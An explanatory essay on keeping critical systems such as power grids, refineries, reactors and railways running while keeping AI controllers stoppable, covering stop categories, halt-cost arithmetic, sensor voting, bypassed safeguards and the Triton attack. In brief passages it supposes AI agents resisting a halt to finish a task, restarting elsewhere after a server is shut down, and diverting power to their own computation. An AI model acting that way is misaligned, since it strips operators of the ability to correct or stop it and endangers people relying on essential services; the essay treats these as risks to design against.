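# Keeping critical systems running while keeping AI stoppable

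## What it means for a critical system to keep running and to be stoppable

A critical system is one whose failure can injure people or cut them off from essential services, such as a power grid, a water supply or the flight controls of an aircraft. Engineers build these systems to keep working despite broken parts, bad weather and deliberate attacks. But many researchers and lawmakers want AI systems to be easy for people to interrupt, because nobody can yet guarantee how an AI system will behave in every situation. When an AI runs part of a critical system, both demands apply, and a measure that helps meet one can prevent the system from meeting the other.

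Suppose an AI balances a city's power grid. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so the AI decides from second to second which generators increase their output and which batteries discharge. Then it starts issuing strange instructions. The operators can switch it off, but the city may lose power if nothing else is ready to balance the grid. If they leave it on, it may damage equipment or cause a blackout itself.

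The example is hypothetical. Grid operation still relies mainly on human operators in control centres, according to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025). Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that outputs nobody can audit limit wider use. Practice is moving towards the example, though. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from models that only forecast to AI agents that call on other software and coordinate whole sequences of grid work. In the Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025, the grid lost about 15 gigawatts of generation within five seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (2026). These figures show how large a grid failure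 can be, but they are not evidence that an AI caused the blackout.

### Availability and denial

Availability is the share of time a system delivers its service when people need it. Engineers usually compute it from two averages, the mean time between failures (MTBF, counted as running time) and the mean time to repair (MTTR):

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A pump that runs for an average of 999 hours before it fails, and takes an hour to repair, has an availability of 99.9%. Google's *Availability Table* shows that this allows 8.76 hours of downtime a year. Lane County's *service availability*, a local government's planning page, gives the limit at 99.99%, or "four nines", as 52.56 minutes a year, and adds that each step up costs more than the last.

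A system can reach four nines (99.99% availability) by failing rarely or by recovering fast. If each repair takes four hours, the system has to run for about four and a half years between failures, but if each repair takes five minutes, it can fail every five weeks. NI, a maker of test equipment, says in its guide *What is Availability?* that going beyond four nines often requires spare parts that technicians can swap in while the system runs.

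To users, a halt is downtime like any other. Stopping a four-nines system for an hour, even for a good reason, exceeds the year's allowance of about 53 minutes. Average availability also doesn't distinguish 53 one-minute interruptions from a single 53-minute outage during a heatwave. *Assured autonomy* (2025) points out that grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand, flows within the limits of the lines, and the system stable against any credible failure, rather than doing so "on average".

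Security engineers also care about availability because attackers target it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partner agencies in six other countries, lists availability among the properties that security protects, alongside confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data) and integrity (outsiders cannot alter it). An attacker can do damage without stealing or changing any data, for example by preventing a hospital from opening its patient records. Denial means deliberately preventing a system from delivering its service.

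When owners install a stop button, they also create a way to deny service. Anyone who can reach the button, or forge the order that triggers it, can shut the system down with one command instead of a serious attack. Defenders concerned about intruders will therefore want few buttons, all heavily guarded, while people worried about the AI itself will want many within easy reach.

### Safe states, spares and fallbacks

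A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. Being switched off is a safe state for a kettle, but a freezer full of vaccines can safely stay off for only a few hours.

*Fail-safe* design puts a system into a safe state when something breaks, usually by stopping it. Many lawnmowers have a bar that the user must hold down, and the blade stops if the user lets go or the cable snaps. *Fail-operational* design keeps the function going after a fault. A car has two separate brake circuits, so a leak in one still leaves the driver with some braking. The choice between the two designs depends on whether stopping the function is safe.

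*Redundancy* means having spare components or copies that take over when one fails or stops. A laptop has redundant power because its battery takes over when someone unplugs it. A *fallback* keeps a service going after a halt, often in a poorer form, as stairs do when a lift is out of order.

The laptop's redundancy also makes it harder to stop, because unplugging it does not turn it off. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions and not only to produce text, have the same problem on a larger scale. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous machinery and AI, notes that shutting down an agent's server may achieve little, since the program can start again elsewhere. Software that replaces a crashed copy will also replace one that was deliberately halted, unless someone has designed it to tell the two apart.

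Copies of an AI are weaker spares than they look, too. Deployments that share a model may share its vulnerabilities, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes. A second copy of the grid AI protects the city against a dead server. It gives no protection against a flaw in the model, because it has the same flaw. (Process plants let several sensors vote on whether to shut down, and they too have to worry about sensors that fail together.)

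A fallback that doesn't use AI avoids this problem. CISA advises owners to ensure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and to plan in advance how to bypass or replace the AI. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) works out such a fallback for electricity. When operators override the AI, a fixed procedure takes over and schedules generation so that the grid can survive the loss of any single component. If power is short, the procedure cuts off districts in rotation but keeps clinics and lifts running. Operators can then switch off the AI without shutting down the grid, which removes the dilemma in the grid example, since it was severe only because nothing else was ready to balance the grid.

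### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine builders worked out long ago that "stop" is not a single action. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 cuts power to the moving parts at once. Schneider Electric describes this as an uncontrolled stop, since nothing steers or brakes the machine under power as it comes to rest.
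- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to a controlled stop, and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

In a category 2 stop, the robot arms described in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* stay on their planned path as they slow. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, allows categories 0 and 1 in an emergency but reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode. The restriction makes sense because a category 2 stop leaves the machine with power, so it can move again.

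The categories carry over to software reasonably well. Killing the grid AI's process outright is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the AI would first hand its current settings to the operators and then shut down. A category 2 stop would pause it with its memory and passwords intact, which makes restarting easier but is a poor idea if the AI is the suspected danger. Category 1 is the gentlest way to end the AI's work for good, but it relies on the suspect system to carry out the handover properly. Perez writes that the question for a chemical plant is partly "what kind of stop it can survive", and with an AI, operators also have to decide how much of the stop to entrust to the AI itself.

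### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple rule helps with the decision itself. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true, *H* the harm from letting a faulty system run, and *D* the harm from losing the service. If the operators leave the system running, the expected harm is *pH*, because the harm arrives only if the alarm is true. If they halt it, the harm is *D*. So they should halt when

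*pH* > *D*

If *p* = 0.02 and *H* = 100 units of harm, then the expected harm of leaving the system running, *pH*, is 2 units. The operators should halt the system if losing the service would do 1 unit of harm, but not if it would do 5, even though there is a one in fifty chance that they are leaving a dangerous system in charge.

A good detector can still produce alarms that are true only 2% of the time. Suppose the grid AI develops one dangerous fault in 10,000 hours, and the detector catches it but also goes off in 49 of the 9,999 healthy hours. The detector errs in fewer than one healthy hour in 200, yet only one alarm in fifty is true because real faults are so rare. CISA tells operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones in this way. If each halt does harm *D*, halting on all fifty alarms does a total harm of 50 when *D* is 1, which is worth accepting to avoid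 a harm of 100. When *D* is 5, the total is 250, more than the harm avoided.

One of the rule's two assumptions is that the halt prevents *H* entirely. That would be false in a scenario Perez describes, in which an AI that allocates energy diverts power to its own computation and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the AI leaves the plants down, and capacity returns only over days. If a halt prevents only half the harm, the test becomes 0.5*pH* > *D*, and in the example above a halt is no longer clearly justified even at *D* = 1.

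The test also assumes that the operators incur *D* whether or not the alarm is true. Sometimes, though, the fault has already knocked out the service, and a justified halt causes no further loss. If *H* counts only the harm on top of that loss, the test becomes *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*. At *p* = 0.02 this barely matters, since 49 in 50 halts are false. At *p* = 0.5 it doubles the largest *D* at which a halt is justified.

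The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs can be hard to estimate. Past outages give an operator a fair idea of *D*. For a rare AI failure, *H* is close to a guess, and anyone who guesses high enough can justify any halt. A company that earns money from every hour of operation is tempted to guess low. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting a minute for better evidence, which is often sensible when there is time.

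When a rider is trapped on an escalator, the case for stopping it is clear, but people still get it wrong. A bystander can see the trapped rider, so *p* is close to 1. *H* may be a death, while *D* is a jolt that might make someone fall. Yet Perez recounts how, in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once had a policy that gave too little weight to the harm of failing to stop an escalator. It kept its stop buttons unpublicised for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall, and it ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled someone.

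*D* also changes over time. In the second year of the grid AI's service, the control room still has people who balanced the grid by hand, and *D* is 1. Ten years later, most of them have retired, the old software has lapsed, and *D* is 5. The rule now forbids the halt it once required, even though the AI is no safer and the alarm is no less reliable. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of utilities' AI use found risk in "growing dependency".

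Dependence can also raise *H*. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks from unintended failures grow as AI becomes embedded in essential services. The rule calls for a halt once *p* exceeds *D*/*H*, so the threshold stays the same if both double. If *D* grows faster, operators need stronger evidence to justify a stop, and they may not get it in time. A working fallback is the most direct way to hold *D* down. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to provide the public with a defined minimum of service during any AI interruption, and finds that neither existing continuity law nor the AI instruments impose one.

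### Five questions about any stop

Critical systems differ widely in how they handle all this, and five questions bring the differences out.

1. Is "off" safe? If it is, a fail-safe design will do. If it is not, somebody has to provide another safe state, or a fallback that takes over before the halt.
2. What does a false stop cost? Most alarms about rare dangers are false, so this cost recurs far more often than the danger does.
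3. Who may order a stop? Stop authority takes both the right to order a halt and the practical ability to bring it about, and different people may hold the two.
4. Can anyone carry out the order in time? Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Among physical harms where a stop was possible but absent, the technical means was missing in 51 cases and the legal authority in 13, a breakdown that Perez labels exploratory.
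5. Does the system have a reason to resist? A train resists a stop only through its momentum. An AI agent with a task to finish may have grounds to prevent a halt, since a halted agent does not finish, and researchers use the word corrigibility for the disposition to accept correction and shutdown anyway.

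## Process plants: safety systems that shut production down

Refineries and chemical plants can burn or explode if the pressure, temperature or level in a vessel goes beyond its limits. Most of their processes are safe when shut down, because the danger subsides once the flow of fuel or raw material stops. Plant engineers have therefore relied on automatic stops for decades, and have worked out their benefits and drawbacks in some detail.

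### How a safety system stops a plant

A *safety instrumented system* is equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Engineers call the automatic stop a trip. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes the simplest version as a chain of three parts: a sensor, a logic solver (a small dedicated computer) and a final element, normally a valve. A refinery can have hundreds of these chains.

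Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of a pipeline in which one stretch can withstand 139 bar and the next only 48. A control valve normally keeps the pressure down. If it fails, the safety system works like this:

1. Three sensors measure the pressure.
2. The logic solver compares the readings with the limit, and orders a trip once at least two of them reach 48 bar.
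3. Two shutdown valves, one behind the other, close. Either one is enough to stop the flow.

Loss of power normally causes a trip too. In a typical design, electricity or compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, and the spring shuts the valve when the supply fails. A cut cable, a dead power supply and a deliberate order all close the valve, so the plant doesn't need power to stop. The drawback is that a blown fuse can halt production.

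IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, normally calls for them to be separate from the control system that runs the plant from minute to minute. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on reliability by Lundteigen and Rausand, illustrates the arrangement with a storage tank. If the control system's valve opens when it shouldn't, the tank can overflow, but a second level sensor with its own logic solver and valve can still cut off the supply. If both systems shared one level sensor and it stuck at "half full", the control system would keep filling the tank and the safety system would not trip.

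The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group, lists five reasons the standard separates safety systems from ordinary control systems. The first is to limit failures that affect both. Most of the others concern maintenance. Engineers change ordinary control software far more often than safety software, and separation lets them do so without reopening, retesting or exposing the safety system. Older designs often had no connection between the two systems, but the association found that it was increasingly common for them to share a network, and sometimes an engineer's workstation. It warns that cyber risk rises with integration.

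A separate safety system also suits a plant where an AI handles routine control. In a 35-day field test, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR had an AI control part of a chemical plant, while the conventional safety system stayed in place to shut it down if necessary. Such a system doesn't have to detect whether the controller is broken, hacked or badly trained, because it responds to measurements such as pressure. But it protects only against dangers that show up in a measurement with a known limit.

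### Missed stops against false stops

A safety system can fail by not stopping a plant that is in danger, or by stopping one unnecessarily, which engineers call a *spurious trip*. Adding sensors can reduce either kind of failure, depending on the voting rule.

Dangerous faults tend to stay hidden. A sensor stuck at a normal reading looks like a working sensor in a healthy plant, so technicians find the fault only when they test the sensor. If such faults occur at rate λ, the chance that a sensor has failed by time *t* after its last test is about λ*t*. Over a test interval *T*, this chance rises from zero to λ*T* and averages λ*T*/2. Engineers call this average the probability of failure on demand (PFD) because it is the chance that the sensor is not working when it is needed.

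If either of two sensors can trip the plant (one out of two), a stop fails only when both sensors have failed. The probability of this is (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3. If the plant trips only when both sensors agree (two out of two), a fault in either one blocks the stop, and the average probability is λ*T*. If any two of three sensors can trip the plant (two out of three), a stop fails when any two have failed. Each of the three possible pairs contributes (λ*T*)²/3, so the average probability is (λ*T*)².

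A fault in the other direction is obvious immediately because the sensor suddenly reports danger. If each sensor has such faults at rate *s* and repairs take time *r*, a single sensor causes spurious trips at rate *s* and a one-out-of-two pair at 2*s*. In a two-out-of-two pair, the first fault occurs at rate 2*s* but causes a trip only if the second sensor also fails before technicians repair the first. This has probability *sr*, so the spurious trip rate is 2*s*²*r*. For two out of three, the first fault occurs at rate 3*s* and either of the two remaining sensors can complete the trip, so the rate is 6*s*²*r*.

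The table shows this calculation for λ = 0.02 per year, *T* = 1 year, *s* = 0.05 per year and *r* = 24 hours.

| Sensors that must agree | Average PFD | Missed stops | Spurious trip rate | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | λ*T*/2 | 1 in 100 | *s* | one in 20 years |
| One of two | (λ*T*)²/3 | 1 in 7,500 | 2*s* | one in 10 years |
| Two of two | λ*T* | 1 in 50 | 2*s*²*r* | one in 73,000 years |
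| Two of three | (λ*T*)² | 1 in 2,500 | 6*s*²*r* | one in about 24,000 years |

One out of two is the best scheme for catching danger, but it trips needlessly twice as often as a single sensor. Two out of two almost never trips needlessly, but misses twice as many real emergencies. Two out of three beats the single sensor on both counts, which is why plants use it so widely. It is the smallest group that can absorb one fault in either direction: forcing a false trip takes two bad sensors, and so does blocking a real one. Other votes are lopsided. With two out of five, Ye's formulas imply that two faults can trip the plant but only four can prevent a trip. (The same counting applies to a quorum of people who can order a halt.)

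A third sensor costs money to buy and test, so plants don't always install one. At a Petronas plant described in Control Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas*, a study found that one-out-of-two voting gave poor availability and that two-out-of-three voting was more reliable. The plant still used one-out-of-two voting where it met the safety requirements.

### Sensors that fail together

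An estimate of one spurious trip in 24,000 years is unrealistically low, because the formulas assume that sensors fail independently. Three identical sensors can fail together if they share a blocked pipe or a design flaw, or if a technician calibrates all of them wrongly.

Engineers usually handle this with a number β, the fraction of faults that disable every sensor at once. The PFD for two out of three becomes

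((1 − β)λ*T*)² + βλ*T*/2

With β = 10% and the other figures as before, the first term is 0.0003 and the second is 0.001. The system now misses about 1 stop in 755, compared with 1 in 2,500 under the simple formula. The rate of spurious trips increases far more, to about one in 200 years, because Ye's formula adds β*s* to it.

Shared faults also limit how much redundancy can help. At β = 10%, no number of identical sensors can make missed stops more than ten times rarer than with a single sensor. More reliable sensors also help less than one might expect, because the independent term shrinks with the square of the fault rate λ and the shared term only in proportion to it. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand with a fault rate less than half as high, shared faults account for about 87% of the total. The remedy is to use sensors that differ in type, position or maintenance crew. Copies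 of one AI model would have a β close to 1 for flaws in the model, so letting them vote on a stop would help very little.

Voting among sensors also doesn't make the logic solver or valves more reliable. Lundteigen and Rausand add up the PFDs of the sensors, logic solver and valves to get the PFD of the whole system. If a plant relies on a single valve that sticks 1 time in 100, it will still fail to shut down about 1 time in 100, however many sensors it has.

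### What a false stop costs

An unnecessary shutdown can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Burns & McDonnell's *Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown*. Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* gives companies an example scale for rating these shutdowns by cost, with a top band of 20 to 50 million euros. Both firms sell advice on safety systems, and costs vary a great deal from plant to plant, but sums of this size explain why owners care about avoiding unnecessary shutdowns.

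Suppose that a process gets into real danger once in ten years, that an accident costs €100 million and that a spurious trip costs €1 million. With β = 10% for both kinds of fault, the four schemes have these expected costs per year, counting only sensor faults:

| Sensors that must agree | Accidents | Spurious trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | €100,000 | €50,000 | €150,000 |
| One of two | €11,000 | €100,000 | €111,000 |
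| Two of two | €200,000 | €5,000 | €205,000 |
| Two of three | €13,000 | €5,000 | €18,000 |

Two out of three has a much lower total cost here. Leaving out the price of the third sensor, one out of two would have the lower total only if a spurious trip cost less than about €23,000.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, note that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, classes spurious trips as safe failures because the plant ends up in a safe state. OREDA, a reliability database from the offshore industry, classes them as critical because they cut production. IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips for each safety function, but Ye finds that safety engineers often neglect this requirement, partly because the standards provide no formula.

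Designers can sometimes avoid false stops by delaying the trip. In a case study in the refining magazine PTQ (2025), designers used a computer simulation of a steam plant to design a trip with a built-in delay at a lower limit. The delay gives the control system a set time to recover from a milder upset before the safety system acts. This only works when engineers know how long the process can safely stay out of bounds, so the designers simulated it first.

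A false stop also creates a safety risk, because staff then have to restart the plant. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) cites an industry finding that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation. A 2010 study led by ExxonMobil found that half of all incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events, as reported in Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’*. If such events took up 5% of a plant's time, incidents would be 19 times as frequent per hour during them as during normal operation. Startup is riskier partly because staff have to stabilize flows, levels and temperatures all at once while running many of the automatic systems by hand, CSB (2005) explained.

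In August 2008, workers at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, were restarting a pesticide unit when a chemical reaction ran out of control and a vessel exploded. CSB (2011) found that the blast killed two workers and injured eight others. The operators had forgotten to fill the vessel with solvent first. An interlock, a device that blocks an action until conditions are right, should have prevented them from adding the reactive chemical. The trade magazine ISHN reported that they had bypassed it, and had done so in earlier operations with their managers' knowledge.

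### Why crews bypass protection

Ye warns that frequent spurious trips undermine operators' trust in a safety system and may lead them to bypass it, temporarily or permanently. The formulas don't account for bypassing, which can reverse their ranking of the schemes. Without bypassing, the one-out-of-two scheme misses the fewest stops, about 1 in 900 with β = 10%. If spurious trips lead the crew to bypass it for one day each year, it will miss about 1 in 260, nearly three times as many as the two-out-of-three scheme.

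The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had bypassed some of its protection for years. On April 20, 2010, gas from a blown-out well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), it was standard practice to set some gas detectors to "inhibited" so that false alarms wouldn't wake sleeping crew members. Inhibited detectors still reported gas to the control panel but didn't sound an alarm.

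Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that he had discovered the inhibited general alarm about a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) reported that he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion. Transocean, the rig's owner, replied that its hundreds of individual alarms were in good condition, "not bypassed and monitored from the bridge". The two accounts are partly compatible, since an inhibited detector still reports to the panel, but a sleeping crew then depends on whoever is watching the panel to raise the alarm.

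The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown. A control panel near the drill floor sat in an enclosure with raised air pressure, which kept flammable gas away from its electrical parts. If the pressure dropped, the power was supposed to cut out. But opening the doors could also lower the pressure, and the crew then had to clear and restart the panel, so they left the shutdown switched off. A crew member had told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years", and that the whole fleet did the same. The Coast Guard could not establish what ignited the gas, so the bypass may have made no difference that night.

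The engines were a harder case. They could ignite gas drawn in through their air intakes, but the detectors there only raised an alarm on the bridge and did not stop them. Several alarms came in, but nobody activated the engine shutdown, and the officer on watch had no training or procedure that told her to. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. It added that the engines powered the thrusters that held the rig over the well. Without them the rig could have drifted and damaged its connection to the well, so a shutdown carried its own risk, and someone had to weigh the two dangers within minutes.

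An automatic trip would have been faster, but it would occasionally have stopped the engines unnecessarily during drilling. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* calls this a catch-22, because a rare, fast blowout may overwhelm the people on watch if the automatic response is inhibited, but letting the computer act carries its own risks.

Even the order to disconnect the rig from the well went wrong. One manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain was supposed to take over in an emergency. There was no clear handover, so the crew were unsure who had the right to order the disconnection, and the captain asked the manager for permission. By then another crew member had already pressed the button. The panel lights looked normal, but he determined that the signal had never left the panel, which meant the crew had already lost the ability to disconnect.

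### An attack on the safety controllers

In 2017 intruders attacked a refinery's shutdown system by putting malicious software, now known as Triton, on its safety controllers. E&E News identified the refinery as Petro Rabigh, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the aim was to prevent the safety systems from working while everything appeared normal. An attacker could then have caused damage without triggering a shutdown. The department's account rests on an indictment of a programmer at a Russian defence ministry institute, and no court has tested it.

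The software contained a mistake. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that the controllers, which check their own code, shut the process down when that check failed. This was fail-safe design applied to the safety system itself.

An article circulated by InfoSec News describes two shutdowns. Staff blamed the first, in June, on a mechanical glitch. On the evening of August 4, part of the complex tripped again, although the engineers on duty could find nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. The owners only then called in investigators, who found the malware. The June mistake is understandable because most unexplained trips are spurious, and one caused by an attack looks like any other.

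Dark Reading's *Indictment against Russian national offers glimpse into methodical targeting of energy firm* reports that weeks later, the attacker broke into the company's business files to find out how it had responded to the shutdown. The software had also copied itself to other safety controllers of the same make within hours. An intruder can deliberately disable several controllers at once, which random faults rarely do, and β does not measure how likely such an attack is.

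An intruder can trigger a stop device, as people have done on railways with forged stop signals, or disable it and leave the plant unprotected. The Triton attackers tried to disable the safety controllers but triggered them instead. Fail-safe controllers are harder to disable but easier to trigger, since they stop the plant whenever they detect tampering. This is a good tradeoff for a refinery, where losing a day's production is much better than an explosion, but a bad one for systems that are dangerous when stopped.

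### A reactor that is only partly off

A nuclear reactor needs both kinds of design. Operators or automatic systems stop the chain reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain it. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and cutting the current lets them fall in within a few seconds. A loss of power therefore shuts down the reactor, much as it closes the valve in a refinery.

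But the fuel stays hot. The chain reaction leaves behind radioactive material that continues to decay, and nobody can switch that off. Approximate figures for a reactor that has run for a long time at 3,000 megawatts of heat are:

| Time since the trip | Share of full heat output | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 6.5% | 195 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.5% | 45 MW |
| 1 day | 0.4% | 12 MW |
| 1 week | 0.2% | 6 MW |

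A day after shutdown, a nuclear reactor's fuel still gives off enough heat to boil away about 400 tonnes of water every 24 hours. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel eventually melts. So engineers make the chain reaction fail-safe and the cooling fail-operational, with spare pumps, diesel generators and batteries.

When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on March 11, 2011, the three reactors then running shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the power grid, and the diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out the generators or the electrical panels they fed, along with the batteries at two of the three reactors. Cooling failed, and over the next few days all three cores melted. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and more than 100,000 people had to leave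 their homes.

The oldest of the three had an emergency condenser that could cool the core without pumps. Its control circuit would close the valves if it detected a broken pipe, to keep radioactive steam from escaping. As a precaution, the circuit treated a loss of power as a broken pipe. Investigators concluded that when the batteries flooded, the circuit signalled the valves to close, and the condenser lost most of its effect. For hours, the managers directing the emergency response believed it was still cooling the reactor.

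## Railways: emergency stops that endangered passengers or were forged

Railway engineers, like refinery engineers, treat stopping as the safe response to almost any fault. But stopping a burning train in a tunnel can be deadly. Railways also made trains so easy to stop that outsiders have been able to do it.

### How a fault stops a train

In the classic railway signal design, a weak electric current runs through the two rails of each stretch of track and holds a switch closed. When a train arrives, its wheels connect the rails, the current bypasses the switch, and the signal behind the train turns red. A snapped rail, a cut wire or a flat battery interrupts the current, which also turns the signal red.

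Train brakes are also designed to apply if their control line fails. Compressed air in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, and each car carries its own tank of air. If the pipe bursts, the pressure drops, and a valve in each car uses the air in the tank to apply the brakes. The EU's current rules for passenger trains (EUR-Lex, 2025) require every vehicle to brake if any kind of brake control line breaks or loses power. If a train comes apart, both parts must stop. The rules also require a device that stops the train if the driver does nothing for a set time, between 5 and 60 seconds.

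A stationary train normally needs very little to stay safe. The signal behind it keeps the next train away, and EU rules require its brakes to hold it on a 4% slope for at least two hours without power. But trains take longer to stop than road vehicles. The same rules allow a high-speed train 3.65 km to stop from 300 km/h, so a driver who sees an obstacle often can't stop in time.

An accident in Tokyo on May 3, 1962, showed the importance of stopping other trains after a collision. Nakao's *Multiple train collision at Mikawashima* describes how a freight train ran past a red signal, derailed and blocked the next track. A passenger train hit it about ten seconds later, injuring 25 people. Passengers then opened the doors with emergency handles, which the railway had installed after a fire in 1951 killed 106 people trapped in a train, and walked along the opposite track towards the station.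 Almost six minutes after that collision, another train ran into the people on the track and the wreck. The accident killed 160 people and injured 296.

Two signal operators working 100 metres from the wreck were busy confirming and reporting the accident and did not stop the third train. Japanese National Railways' policy had been to stop trains only when absolutely necessary. After the accident, it told staff to stop trains as soon as any accident happened, whatever its scale. This was clearly right for collisions, because failing to stop a train can kill many people, while a needless stop causes only a delay of some minutes.

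### The fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel

The railway's manual applied the same rule to fires, including those in tunnels. Two trains caught fire within three years in Fukui prefecture's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 km long. *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire* (Hisamune and Nakayama, 2015) compares what the crews did.

In December 1969, a conductor found a fire in the generator car of a sleeper express with about 500 people on board. The manual required the driver to stop immediately. But the train was in a tunnel, and the driver judged that stopping there would hinder both firefighting and evacuation, so the train kept going while the crew moved passengers away from the fire. It stopped 300 metres beyond the tunnel, about seven minutes after the conductor found the fire, and firefighters put the fire out. Nobody was hurt. The railway punished the driver for breaking the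 rule.

On November 6, 1972, the dining car of another night express, the Kitaguni, caught fire in the tunnel with about 760 people on board. This time the crew obeyed the manual:

- At about 1:10 a.m., passengers reported the fire.
- At 1:13, the driver stopped the train 5.3 km from one end of the tunnel. Fire extinguishers failed to put out the fire.
- The crew then uncoupled the rear cars, but could not free the front ones from the burning car. They decided to drive the front of the train out of the tunnel anyway.
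- At 1:52, the power failed. When the driver phoned to ask for it back, the control centre refused, because it feared electrocuting people on the track.

Thirty people died, all of carbon monoxide poisoning, and another 714 were injured, according to Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel*. The order to leave the train did not reach everyone in the front cars. About 250 people survived by boarding an express that had stopped at a red signal on the other track. When the signal cleared, the express driver moved forward slowly, found the passengers, took them on board and backed out of the tunnel.

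Hisamune and Nakayama estimate that the Kitaguni would have been out of the tunnel in five to ten minutes if it had kept going. The crew could still have stopped later if they had kept moving, but once they had stopped and the power had failed, they could not start the train again. The researchers blame the railway for punishing the 1969 driver, which taught other crews to follow the rule, and for not studying why that evacuation had gone so well.

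Two fires are weak evidence that driving on is safer. They started in different parts of the train, and a moving train makes a wind that could spread flames and smoke to the cars behind. The railway therefore ran tests in which it burned real trains. *Behavior of a Fire on a Running Train* (Takita, 1976) described tests on standing and running trains, including how heat, smoke and gas affected people in the neighbouring cars. After further tests, some in tunnels, *Research on Prevention of Train Fire* (Takita, 1977) concluded that a train that catches fire in a tunnel should keep going.

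The railway accordingly changed its manual to require drivers to leave the tunnel before stopping if the train could still run. It also withdrew the 1969 driver's punishment.

The new rule didn't cover trains that could no longer run. In May 2011, an express on the northern island of Hokkaido caught fire and stopped in a tunnel. Nobody died, but only because the passengers decided for themselves to get out. According to Mass Transit's *Sapporo*, all the Japan Railways companies urged drivers in their manuals not to stop in tunnels, but gave no clear instructions for a train that had already stopped in one.

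### Trains that have to keep running while on fire

In November 1996, a shuttle carrying lorries entered the Channel Tunnel from France with a fire on board. The policy was to drive through to Britain, but the driver stopped 19 km into the tunnel after a warning of a serious fault. Smoke soon surrounded the front of the train, and the locomotive then lost power. All 34 people on board escaped into the parallel service tunnel with only minor injuries.

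A fire can also trigger a train's fail-safe brakes by burning through the line that holds them off. EU rules now require passenger trains to withstand this for a limited time. Trains built for tunnels of any length must keep both their motors and their brakes working for 15 minutes at 80 km/h or more during a fire, long enough to travel at least 20 km. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014), which covers tunnel safety, allows at most 20 km between the places equipped for evacuation and firefighting in tunnels for these trains.

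Trains restricted to shorter tunnels have to keep their brakes under control for only four minutes. Their limit is 5 km, which a train at 80 km/h covers in just under four minutes. In both cases the train has to be fail-operational for long enough to reach a place where stopping is safe. This resembles a category 1 stop on a machine, which keeps the power on until the machine has stopped.

According to the European Commission, a long stop in a tunnel is not in itself a threat if there is no fire, but it may lead passengers to climb out on their own. Most of the victims at Mikawashima were on the track because they had climbed out on their own.

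### When a driver can overrule a passenger

A passenger who pulls an emergency brake can strand a burning train, as the old Japanese rule did, so railways with long tunnels needed a way for the driver to override the passenger. Under the EU rules, pulling the handle alerts the driver, and the train brakes automatically if the driver doesn't acknowledge the alarm within about ten seconds. The driver can cancel this braking at any time, and the rules set no limit on how long the train may then keep running. The BSI standard *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system* gives the purpose as letting the driver keep the train moving or stop it at a safe location.

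Any passenger can request a stop, but only the driver can delay it, and must acknowledge the alarm to do so. An unconscious driver can't do this, so the train stops. To help the driver decide, the system must let them talk to people where the alarm was raised or to staff on board.

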